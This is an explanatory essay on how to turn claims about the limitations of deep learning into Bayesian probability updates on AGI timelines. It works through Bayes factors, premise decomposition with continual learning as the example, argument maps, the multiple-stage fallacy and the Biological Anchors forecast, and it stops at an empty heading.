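# Turning technical arguments about AI into probability updates on AI timelines

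## Timelines, odds and Bayes factors

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next piece of a text. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that they cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack an internal model of the world, any grounding in the senses and the capacity to plan. Limitation claims like his are common in debates about when advanced AI will arrive. They hold that current methods lack some ability and that advanced AI needs it. The usual conclusion is that advanced AI is further off than people think.

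Suppose somebody gave a 30% chance to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work, by 2035, and then read LeCun and found his argument fairly persuasive. The argument doesn't determine whether the 30% should become 25%, 15% or 3%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, quotes LeCun's own estimate from 2024 that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later dates. But that forecast reflects everything he knows, so nobody can tell from it how much the limitation claim affected his estimate.

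### Timelines

A timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which AI first meets some defined standard. Forecasters usually draw it as a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that AI has met the standard by each year. The curve never falls, and it need not reach 100%, since a forecaster may think AI might never meet the standard.

A date such as "AGI in 2047" is usually one point on such a curve, the median, where it crosses 50%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked each researcher in their survey for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, and averaged the curves. For what they call high-level machine intelligence, the average curve stood at 10% in 2027 and at 50% in 2047. Anyone who repeats only the second figure drops the first, which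 may matter more to a government that has to prepare. The fitting and the averaging also involve judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

Some published medians are conditional, which is easy to miss. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050, with a 25% chance before 2039 and a 75% chance before 2065. Those figures are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying by 80% gives unconditional probabilities of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls some years after 2050. This calculation is rough because the medians may come from different people.

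### Milestones

A timeline's curve means little until someone has defined its milestone, the event the timeline describes. The term "AGI" is not enough by itself, because its meaning has drifted since it was a term used in technical papers, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Sarma and colleagues collect eight definitions from forecasts and industry documents. Some concern what a system can do, such as most economically valuable work at or above human level, or all of AI research. Others concern consequences, such as a change in society as large as the Industrial Revolution.

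Sarma and colleagues also separate three stages that forecasters often conflate. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later it enters widely used products, and later still it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. The gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

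Small changes in wording can matter as much as large changes in concept. Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the median answer was 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead of every task, a milestone they call full automation of labour, the median was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues say the second milestone requires economic deployment. The survey's wording does not support that, since both questions included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption", although Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents read it that way anyway. They do not know what causes the gap.

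Metaculus, a site where volunteers post and update forecasts, offers a cleaner comparison. It hosts one question about the first "weakly general" AI system and another, with stricter criteria, about the first "general" one. During 2026 the community forecast was September 2027 for the weaker milestone and November 2030 for the stronger one, about three years later. The two questions had similar numbers of forecasters.

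The choice of milestone also determines which claims about AI's limitations are relevant. The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Someone convinced that AI handles the physical world badly has only a weak reason to lower their probability for that milestone, but a much stronger reason to lower it for machines that do every task.

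### How far the methods spread

Timeline estimates vary with the forecasting method as well as the definition of AGI. The 2047 median came from expert surveys. Crowd forecasters, whom platforms reward for accuracy, moved their estimate from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though for a milestone with a lower bar than most definitions of AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that these forecasters have a good record on short, well-specified questions, but that nobody knows whether it carries over to this one.

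Compute-centric models estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level system and then project when developers will be able to afford it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra based her estimates on biology, for instance on the computing power of the human brain, and arrived at a median of around 2050. Two years later, after faster progress than she had assumed, she moved to about 2040, and analysts who put newer trends into such models get about 2030. The research group Epoch AI bases its estimates on measured regularities in how models improve with scale, not on the brain, and its central scenario gives about 2033. These models make their assumptions explicit, so a critic can attack them one at a time. But the results are sensitive to those assumptions. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and a modest change in them can move the answer by decades.

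In his method of semi-informative priors, Tom Davidson ignores technical detail and treats AI research as a series of attempts that have not yet produced AGI, then estimates the chance that a future attempt succeeds. His central estimate ranges from the 2030s to the middle of the century, depending on what he counts as an attempt and how fast research inputs grow. Trend extrapolation extends measured trends, such as the length of task that AI agents can complete. It gives dates for particular abilities, but a forecaster still has to decide which ability amounts to AGI.

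No one can rank these methods by their record on AGI, because AGI has not arrived. Shorter-term forecasts give some evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasts from the previous 18 months underestimated AI progress. Some forecasters have since given much earlier dates than those in the RAND review. For example, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

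Sarma and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to whether scaling up existing deep learning will be enough for AGI, which is the question limitation claims are meant to answer. Experts who think scaling will suffice, with incremental improvements, expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who think a few targeted innovations are missing expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who think deep learning has fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. Someone who is unsure which camp is right needs a rule for updating, because they can't work out from these ranges how far to shift their forecast after hearing one more argument.

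### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The prior is what a forecaster believed before taking the evidence into account, and the posterior is what she should believe afterwards. The Bayes factor, also called the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

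Suppose a forecaster gives "AGI by 2035" a prior of 30%, then learns that the best current models fail some test of planning. She thinks this failure had an 80% chance of happening if AGI is not coming by 2035 and a 40% chance if it is. The Bayes factor is then 0.40/0.80, or 1/2, so her odds fall from 0.43 to 0.21. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 17.6%. If she had thought the failure only 8% likely if AGI is coming by 2035, the Bayes factor would have been 1/10 and the posterior 4.1%.

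The second judgement is much harder to justify than it looks. No probability exceeds 1, so a factor of 1/10 requires the evidence to have had at most a 10% chance if AGI is coming by 2035. Someone who would have expected models to fail the test at this stage in either case should use a factor close to 1 and barely update. Intuition most often goes wrong here, because even a serious limitation is weak evidence about dates if it would also be present nine years before AGI.

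A number attached to a limitation of AI is not a Bayes factor. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, puts large language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. This is an estimate of how far they are from full intelligence. To use it in Bayes' rule, a forecaster would need to know how likely an expert such as Sutton would be to give the same estimate if AGI were close and if it were far away.

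Five Bayes factors have the following effects on three different priors:

| Bayes factor | Bits | Prior 10% | Prior 30% | Prior 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | 18.2% | 46.2% | 75.0% |
| 4/5 | −0.3 | 8.2% | 25.5% | 54.5% |
| 1/2 | −1 | 5.3% | 17.6% | 42.9% |
| 1/4 | −2 | 2.7% | 9.7% | 27.3% |
| 1/10 | −3.3 | 1.1% | 4.1% | 13.0% |

A Bayes factor of 1/2 lowers a prior of 60% by 17 percentage points, but a prior of 10% by fewer than 5. Two readers who agree on the strength of an argument can therefore report very different changes and end up with very different probabilities of AGI. So it makes more sense to argue about the factor than about how many points an argument should take off.

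Bits are another way to measure evidence. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the Bayes factor, so one bit doubles or halves the odds. Bits are convenient because you can add them instead of multiplying Bayes factors. Two arguments worth one bit each against AGI by 2035 make two bits, which takes a probability of 30% down to 9.7%. Adding them is valid only if the arguments are independent, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, hearing one does not make the other more or less likely. A second essay that repeats LeCun's reasoning in new words adds almost no evidence for a reader who has already counted the first.

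### From one year to the whole curve

Updating the probability of a yes-or-no hypothesis such as "AGI by 2035" requires two likelihoods. Updating a whole timeline requires a likelihood for every possible year of arrival and another for "never". The forecaster multiplies the prior probability of each outcome by the probability of the evidence given that outcome, then rescales the results so that they sum to 100%.

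Suppose a prior timeline gives 30% to AGI by 2035, 30% to 2036–2050, 20% to the rest of the century and 20% to later or never. One claim about a limitation might be half as probable if AGI arrives by 2035 as if it arrives later or never. A second claim might come with a credible account of how researchers could supply the missing piece within about fifteen years. That claim might also be half as probable if AGI arrives by 2035 as if it arrives after 2050 or never, but one and a half times as probable if it arrives in 2036–2050.

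| AGI by | Prior | After the first claim | After the second claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 30% | 17.6% | 15% |
| 2050 | 60% | 52.9% | 60% |
| 2100 | 80% | 76.5% | 80% |

The first claim lowers the whole curve, by an amount that shrinks from 12 points in 2035 to under 4 in 2100. The second moves probability from the early years to the middle ones and leaves the figures for 2050 and 2100 unchanged. A reader who looked only at 2035 would think the two claims nearly equal in force. A commenter on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, observed that evidence for longer timelines may also leave a forecaster less confident than before, because it spreads the uncertainty over more years in the right tail. Working with a single year keeps the arithmetic manageable but hides these changes in the curve's shape.

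The arithmetic of an update is easy, and forecasters have found five ways to get its inputs from a claim that AI has some limitation. The first is to split the claim into premises, give each a probability and combine them. The second is to estimate the Bayes factor directly, by judging how often the same evidence would turn up in worlds where AGI is near and in worlds where it is far. The third is to treat the missing ability as an idea that nobody has had yet, and model how long such ideas take to arrive. The fourth is to ask a panel of experts and combine their answers by a fixed procedure. The fifth is to make a conditional forecast, stating in advance the probability of AGI by 2035 if models pass a particular test and the probability if they fail it.

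## Splitting a claim into premises and giving each a probability

Nobody can get from "deep learning lacks X" to a later date for AGI without some further claims. Someone who concludes from it that AGI will not arrive by 2035 has to believe four things:

- Absence: current systems lack X.
- Need: AGI requires X, or a substitute that is no easier to build.
- Scaling: larger versions of present methods will not supply X by 2035.
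- Delay: researchers will not find another way to supply X by 2035.

The conclusion follows if all four premises hold. If any one fails, the argument gives no reason to expect a delay, although AGI may still come late for other reasons. A model's failure on a test of some ability is evidence for the absence premise, but it bears much less on the others, which are often more uncertain.

### Continual learning as an example

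Continual learning is the ability to learn from experience after training and retain the lessons. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are adjustable numbers. Developers fix the weights before release, so nothing a user teaches the model in conversation changes them. Further training on new material tends to overwrite what the model learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers first saw in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck to general intelligence and that nobody would solve it within the next few years. Transformer's news article *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) traces the debate that followed, in which prominent people have disputed nearly every premise.

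Whether current models lack continual learning depends on what counts as learning. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by what changes with experience. A frozen system doesn't change. A system with in-context learning accumulates information during a session and loses it at the end. A system with storage-based learning writes notes to an external store and reads them in later sessions. A system with parameter-based learning changes its own weights, or other parts of itself, after release. Chatbots with a memory feature already learn in context and from storage, while changing the weights after release is still mainly a research topic. The premise that current models lack continual learning is therefore true if learning means changing the weights, but not if it includes saving notes and reading them later.

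Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system by its internal state, which may include its past conversations, notes and weights, and by the distribution of answers it gives to a question in that state. A frozen system's state never changes, so it gives the same distribution of answers in its hundredth session as in its first. Comparing the two distributions tests whether a system has adapted at all, but not whether it has become better at anything, which is what an employer would mean by learning.

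Testing the limitation claim requires a comparison over time. Researchers could give one copy of a system several weeks of connected work, such as maintaining one company's software, and then set that copy and a fresh one the same new tasks. The experienced copy's lead would measure what it had learned, and its scores on unrelated older tasks would show what it had forgotten. Researchers could compare these results with those of a person doing the same work. Published tests are narrower. HOPE, an experimental Google model designed for continual learning, forgot less than standard models, but Transformer points out that Google did not test whether it could acquire new skills in real-world settings.

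### The argument map

An argument map is a diagram that shows which premises support a conclusion and which objections challenge those premises. In this one, the conclusion, "the lack of continual learning will prevent AGI by 2035", is at the top. A single bracket joins the four premises beneath it because the conclusion needs all of them. Each objection is attached below the premise it challenges.

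One objection to the absence premise is that models can already process one or two million tokens of text at once, look things up in a database and keep notes on a user. The usual answer is that a model with notes still has to reread them each time, like someone who cannot form new memories. Both sides can agree on these facts once they adopt the distinctions that Pacchiardi and colleagues draw. The remaining question, whether notes are good enough, belongs under the need premise.

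The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the need premise, arguing that language models stuck near current levels without continual learning would still transform the world. The length of task that models can complete has kept growing even though their weights stay fixed after release, which lends his argument some support. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. But the choice of milestone matters, because a system may transform the economy and still fall short of a professional who has spent five years learning one firm's business. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI uses this kind of comparison.

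Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, disputes the scaling premise. He expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without any special algorithm. But some evidence suggests that larger language models forget more than smaller ones when developers train them further. Lambert's view could also count as an objection to the need premise, if scaling produces only a substitute for continual learning. Anyone mapping the argument has to count his view against just one of these premises, since counting it twice would make the case against the argument look stronger than it is.

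The delay premise has drawn the most confident objections. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said the field was three to five big papers away from a solution. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, is much less hopeful and says Google's new designs probably just make models forget a little less. To learn as people do, a system would have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was solving, which nobody has demonstrated.

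Another common reply is that machines must be able to learn continually because brains do. This is compatible with all four premises, since someone can accept the whole limitation argument and still expect machines to learn continually in 2045.

### From the map to a probability

The chance that several premises all hold is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second if the first holds, times the chance of the third if both of those hold, and so on. For the four premises here:

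P(all four) = P(absence) × P(need | absence) × P(scaling | absence, need) × P(delay | absence, need, scaling)

The vertical bar means "given". This identity holds for any four claims in any order, whether or not they are related.

Suppose a forecaster gives the absence premise a probability of 90%. Assuming it is true, she gives the need premise 60%. Given both, she gives the scaling premise 70%, and given all three, she gives the delay premise 40%. The product is about 15%.

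That figure is the probability that the argument is sound, not the probability that AGI fails to arrive by 2035. To update her forecast, she also needs the probability of AGI by 2035 if the argument is not sound. If her original 30% made no allowance for this obstacle, she can use 30% for this second probability, and her new forecast is 0.85 × 30%, or 25.5%, equivalent to applying a Bayes factor of about 4/5. If she had already allowed a 10% chance that a missing ability of this kind would block AGI, her 30% includes part of the argument's effect, and her forecast falls only to about 28%.

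Working backwards shows how convincing a limitation argument must be to justify a given change from 30%. The last column shows the probability each of the four premises needs, given the earlier ones, if that probability is the same for all four.

| New forecast for AGI by 2035 | Chance that all four premises hold | Chance of each premise |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17% | 64% |
| 15% | 50% | 84% |
| 3% | 90% | 97% |

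Somebody who finds each of the four steps in LeCun's argument "fairly persuasive" might mean 64% or 84%, and these lead to very different forecasts. Dropping from 30% to 3% would take about 97% on every step, and almost nobody means that, especially when one step is a claim about what thousands of researchers will fail to invent in nine years. A reader who makes that drop after one such essay has almost certainly gone too far, unless the essay also changed their mind about something else.

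### Premises that share a cause

The conditional probabilities are hard to estimate when the premises have a common cause, as the scaling and delay premises do. If lasting learning requires a fundamentally different design, scaling is less likely to produce it, and researchers are likely to take longer to find that design.

A Bayesian network represents such links explicitly, as arrows in a diagram of uncertain claims. Each claim has a table giving its probability for every combination of truth values of the claims pointing to it. The forecaster could add the claim "continual learning needs a new design" and give it 50%. She gives the scaling premise 95% if this claim is true and 45% if it is false, and the delay premise 55% if it is true and 10% if it is false. Averaging over the two cases gives 70% for the scaling premise and 32.5% for the delay premise.

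Multiplying those two averages gives 23%, but the network gives 28% because the two premises tend to be true together. If, in 2028, a much larger model still fails to retain what it learns, her probability that a new design is necessary rises from 50% to 68%. That raises her probability for the delay premise from 32.5% to about 40%, although the experiment tested only scaling. Multiplying would also give 28% if she estimated the 40% correctly at the start, but the network lets her calculate the 40% from simpler judgements.

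A Bayesian network can require many probability judgements. A claim that depends directly on four yes-or-no claims needs 16 probabilities, one for each combination of true and false, and a claim that depends on ten needs 1,024. People who build these networks therefore leave out many links, and a critic can always ask whether an omitted link matters.

### Larger maps

Research groups have drawn maps like this for whole debates, though mostly without the numbers. The best known is the *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), which extended Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk. It focuses on catastrophic risk, but one part covers the paths to high-level machine intelligence, including inputs such as progress in hardware and neuroscience. Each node is a hypothesis, and an arrow from one to another means that learning about the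 first should change the probability of the second, whether or not the first causes it.

The team built the map in Analytica, modelling software that can take a probability for each node and calculate the results by running many random simulations. They planned to fill in the probabilities with experts' estimates, which users could replace with their own. They treated collecting these estimates as separate work, and in *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* they were still asking readers how to proceed with it. The project made it easier to say where two people disagree, but it did not establish how far any particular disagreement should move a timeline. More broadly, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that existing work on catastrophic risk usually handles uncertainty through narrative and multiple scenarios, not explicit probabilities.

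Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) made a map closer to the subject of timelines in *Artificial Canaries*. They took the limitations of machine learning that 25 experts had named in interviews, turned each into a milestone, and drew arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. A milestone is a "canary", an early warning of rapid progress, if it has many outgoing arrows or must be reached before an important later one.

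They found three candidates. The first is forming abstract representations whose parts a system can recombine, and the second is reasoning about things it cannot observe. The third is flexible memory, the ability to store, recognise and reuse knowledge, which they thought would unlock continual learning and other abilities.

This affects the arithmetic because claims about AI's limitations often come in groups. An essay may list continual learning, updating old beliefs and learning from changing data as three separate missing abilities. On Cremer and Whittlestone's map, all three depend on flexible memory, so one advance might provide them all, and multiplying three separate chances of success would give far too low an estimate. The map is weak evidence, though, because Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves as an illustration, while their method calls for a varied group of experts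 to do it. They also left out probabilities, warning that numbers might give a false sense of certainty on questions this broad.

### Ten steps to less than 1%

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the probability that AI will be able to do nearly all human work, at human cost or less, by 2043. They divided the path to this milestone into ten steps and estimated the probability of each happening by 2043, given the steps before it. They wrote the essay for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research.

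| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
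| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The probabilities of the two software steps multiply to 24%. The three hardware steps lower the product to about 1%, and accounting for the five possible derailments lowers it to 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that a result above 10% seems to require unreasonably high probabilities at each step.

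The product of many probabilities shrinks quickly even when each step looks likely. Ten steps at 90% give 35%, and ten at 80% give 11%. A forecaster who is slightly too cautious at each step will be far too cautious at the end. The geometric mean of the probabilities in the table is about 58%, and raising it to 80% would multiply the final answer by more than 25.

### Do long chains understate probability?

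Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thinks that multiplying the probabilities of many stages usually gives too low an answer. His post *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, written during the 2016 Republican primaries, discusses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

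Yudkowsky describes three errors that can make an event look too improbable when people split it into steps. People estimate the later steps as if the earlier ones had not happened. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also tend to give each step a middling probability, so any event can look improbable if it is divided into enough steps. He thinks people make the first error even when they know about it, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one would.

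That error can be large. Suppose a path has ten steps, and there is a 50% chance that each step succeeds 95% of the time and a 50% chance that each succeeds 65% of the time. At the outset, each step has an 80% chance of success, and multiplying ten of those gives 11%, but the actual probability of passing all ten is 31%. When a forecaster estimates the tenth step, she should imagine that she has already seen nine successes in a row. She would then be almost sure that the 95% rate applies, and would give the tenth step 94% instead of 80%.

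Allyn-Feuer and Sanders addressed this objection in the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. They agreed that AI progress, running costs and the necessary scale of manufacturing are massively correlated, and said they had allowed for this. Their 46% for chips and power assumes the earlier steps have succeeded, and would have been much lower without that assumption.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that conditional probabilities do not solve the problem, because most of the ten steps are not real requirements. Better algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and a sufficiently capable AI could do useful work with crude robots. He compared the method to giving a 1/32 chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities is above its average, on the grounds that each quantity must be above its own average. The right answer is 1/2, since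 a high value in one can offset a low value in another. On this view, war or slow chip production makes AGI harder by some amount, and a forecaster should add up such effects instead of treating the absence of each as a requirement.

Sanders rejected the comparison and asked Christiano for his own ten probabilities. Christiano said he could not supply them because he did not know what events some of the steps referred to. For example, he could not tell whether "algorithms for AGI" meant algorithms that work with any amount of computing power or with a realistic amount. He also thought the step about running costs implied the conclusion by itself. Sanders replied that the derailment steps gave the odds that wars and pandemics would not delay AGI past 2043, rather than the odds of avoiding them altogether. They came closest to agreeing on the source of the dispute, which was how much AI will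 speed up its own development. If the speedup is large, one early success makes all the later ones much more likely.

Christiano's structural point is right for at least some of the steps, and a further objection in the forum discussion shows how much the structure affects the result. The chain includes five events that could derail progress but leaves out events that could advance it, such as an international race or an expensive AGI that is good enough at science to make the missing breakthroughs. If three such events each had a 5% chance of putting the world on track, the estimate would rise from 0.4% to about 14%, and at 1% each it would rise to about 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that giving such scenarios explicit probabilities produces much higher numbers. Raising their lowest estimate, the 16% for running costs, to 50% lifts the product only to 1.2%.

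Multiplying the probabilities of stages is not itself a fallacy. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, and recalled that its top forecasters broke events into stages all the time. Yudkowsky gave examples of the method failing but did not measure how often it fails. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which someone can make an event look likely by listing many routes to it and slightly overestimating the probability of each. With ten independent routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% if each has a 10% chance, but 40% if each has a 5% chance.

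The direction of the bias depends on the conclusion. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the probabilities of the steps towards AGI, so any underestimates made AGI look less likely. When the steps support a claim that some limitation will delay AGI, underestimates make the delay look less likely instead. A sceptic about scaling could fairly complain that four cautious estimates had reduced the probability of a well-argued claim to 15%.

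### Controlled tests

Researchers have tested whether maps and networks improve people's reasoning, both on problems with known answers and in the classroom. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) reports on a 12-week university seminar in which students mapped the arguments in philosophy papers and received feedback every week. Their scores on logical reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than a control group's. Markers who did not know which students had taken the seminar rated the seminar students' essays 0.87 standard deviations higher than essays by students from a parallel lecture course. These effects are large for teaching, but the researchers did not assign students at random, and the seminar offered much more individual attention than a lecture course, so the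 maps may not account for all of the improvement.

BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) is software, funded by an American intelligence research programme, that helps a group build a Bayesian network. Members first work alone, then see one another's answers and revise their own. In *Individuals vs. BARD*, Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 256 people either to one of 25 teams using BARD or to work alone with ordinary office software, which 58 of them did. Over five weeks, everyone worked on three problems that required combining uncertain evidence and contained tempting fallacies. The BARD teams scored higher on every problem, by 1.4 to 2.2 control-group standard deviations.

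That comparison can't separate the effects of the BARD teams' network tool, special training and colleagues. In two earlier experiments from the same project, individuals who built networks in BARD outscored a control group by about 0.8 standard deviations, and a small amount of exchange between people improved the structure of their networks by 0.5 to 1.3. Building the network therefore seems to help even without a team.

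These results support using a network to combine probabilities, which people do badly in their heads, but they do not show that using one improves forecasts of AI. The BARD problems had correct solutions and gave participants the information they needed. In a timeline argument, people can dispute both the structure and the probabilities, so a group can calculate correctly from a flawed network.

### One wrong parameter

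Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report shows how a bad input can distort the result of a careful decomposition. Cotra estimated the date of AGI from how much computation its training would need and how fast the available computation would grow. She estimated the requirement by taking a weighted average of several guesses from biology, the "anchors". She estimated the growth in "effective compute" by multiplying together trends in spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress (improvements that let developers reach the same result with less computation).

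Most published criticism concerned the anchors. One anchor was an estimate of the computation performed by all animals over evolutionary history, nearly all of it by nematode worms. But the blogger Scott Alexander argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the anchors mattered little and that one growth rate caused most of the forecast's error. Cotra had assumed algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, but later data from Epoch AI put it at about 200%. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this led her to estimate that effective compute was growing 3.6-fold a year, when the actual rate was 10.7-fold.

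In a simplified version of the model, suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute of the largest training run of 2020. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it reaches that level in about 22 years, in 2042. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress brings the date forward to 2033, and correcting the rest gives 2032. An anchor that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by less than two years at 3.6-fold growth. Errors in the growth rate matter more because they compound every year, while an error in the requirement enters only once. Cotra's own median was later than 2042, partly because she expected growth to slow down.

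She had warned readers about this input, writing that "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source measured how much less computation researchers needed in 2019 than in 2012 to match an early image-recognition system called AlexNet. The requirement had halved every 16 months, or progress of about 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress for AGI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a system nobody has built, and because AGI might need separate advances in several areas. Both reasons were sensible, but later research found that measured progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

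When the analyst John Crox put Epoch's figures into a later version of the model in 2025, it gave AGI in 2030. Alexander takes this as support for the structure of Cotra's model, since changing a few numbers would have produced a forecast in 2020 that looks prescient now. Critics reply that a method is useless if its inputs are wrong, and that averaging several anchors cannot help if none of them has a real connection to the quantity being estimated. They also dispute his view that no paradigm change upset Cotra's model. Since 2024, developers have made AI models more capable by letting them compute for longer before they answer, and the critics count this as the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted in his attack on the report. Alexander considers it too small to explain the error.

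Neither side can settle the matter yet, because AGI has not arrived and the 2030 date comes from a corrected model. Measured growth in effective compute was much faster than Cotra assumed, and most forecasters now expect AGI sooner. Both are evidence that her forecast was too late, though the forecasters could also be wrong.

The report let readers change the inputs, but it still gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had identified one reason by 2022. The model treated the rates of improvement in hardware prices and algorithms as single fixed numbers, although nobody knew them exactly. In the simplified version, a forecaster who gave equal weight to 30% and 200% for algorithmic progress would have put half her probability on 2033 and half on 2042. She would have seen that this one input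 changed the date by nine years, and that she had studied it least. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups run this kind of sensitivity analysis on every influential compute-based model. The same check works on a limitation claim. In the continual-learning example, raising the delay premise from 40% to 80% lowers the forecast for AGI by 2035 from 25.5% to 21%, while raising the absence premise from 90% to 100% changes it by half a percentage point.

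## Estimating a Bayes factor

Splitting a claim into premises works when the claim is an argument with clear steps. Much of what changes people's minds about AI, such as a benchmark score, an interview or a company's report about itself, has no such steps. In these cases, a forecaster can estimate the Bayes factor directly by writing down what she has learned, naming the rival hypotheses, and judging how probable the evidence would be if each were true.

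I. J. Good's *Weight of Evidence* surveys the terms and history of this approach. Good, a statistician, worked with Alan Turing on German naval codes during the Second World War, when the codebreakers used Bayes factors to decide which machine settings were worth testing. Weight of evidence can be measured in bits, but Turing used decibans, each of which multiplies the odds by about 1.26. Good thought a deciban was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that intuition can detect. One deciban in favour of AGI by 2035 raises a 30% forecast to 35%, so intuition is unlikely to settle whether an argument should move the forecast by two percentage points or three.

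### Writing the evidence down

Early in 2026, Anthropic appeared to claim that its model Claude Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He wrote that if the AI were really as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, his median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away. But he thought a speed-up that large was very unlikely, and his own estimate was about 1.55 times.

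Greenblatt could say both things because staff being four times as productive is different evidence from Anthropic reporting a survey that put the figure at four. Fourfold productivity would be very improbable if automation were far away, but Anthropic could easily get that survey result with a true figure of 1.5. Staff may count tasks they would never have bothered with before, and Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey's questions. A forecaster usually observes a report of a fact, so she should estimate the probability of the report.

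The hypotheses also need to be chosen carefully. The odds form of Bayes' rule applies directly to "AGI by 2035" and "no AGI by 2035" because they cover every possibility. "AGI by 2030" and "AGI never" leave out AGI arriving after 2030, so a Bayes factor comparing them doesn't measure the evidence for AGI arriving in, for example, 2045.

People use the word "evidence" for a test that models fail, for the fact that an expert says models lack some ability, and for the expert's reasoning. An essay about the limits of deep learning often contains all three, and each requires a different pair of probabilities.

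### Tests that models fail

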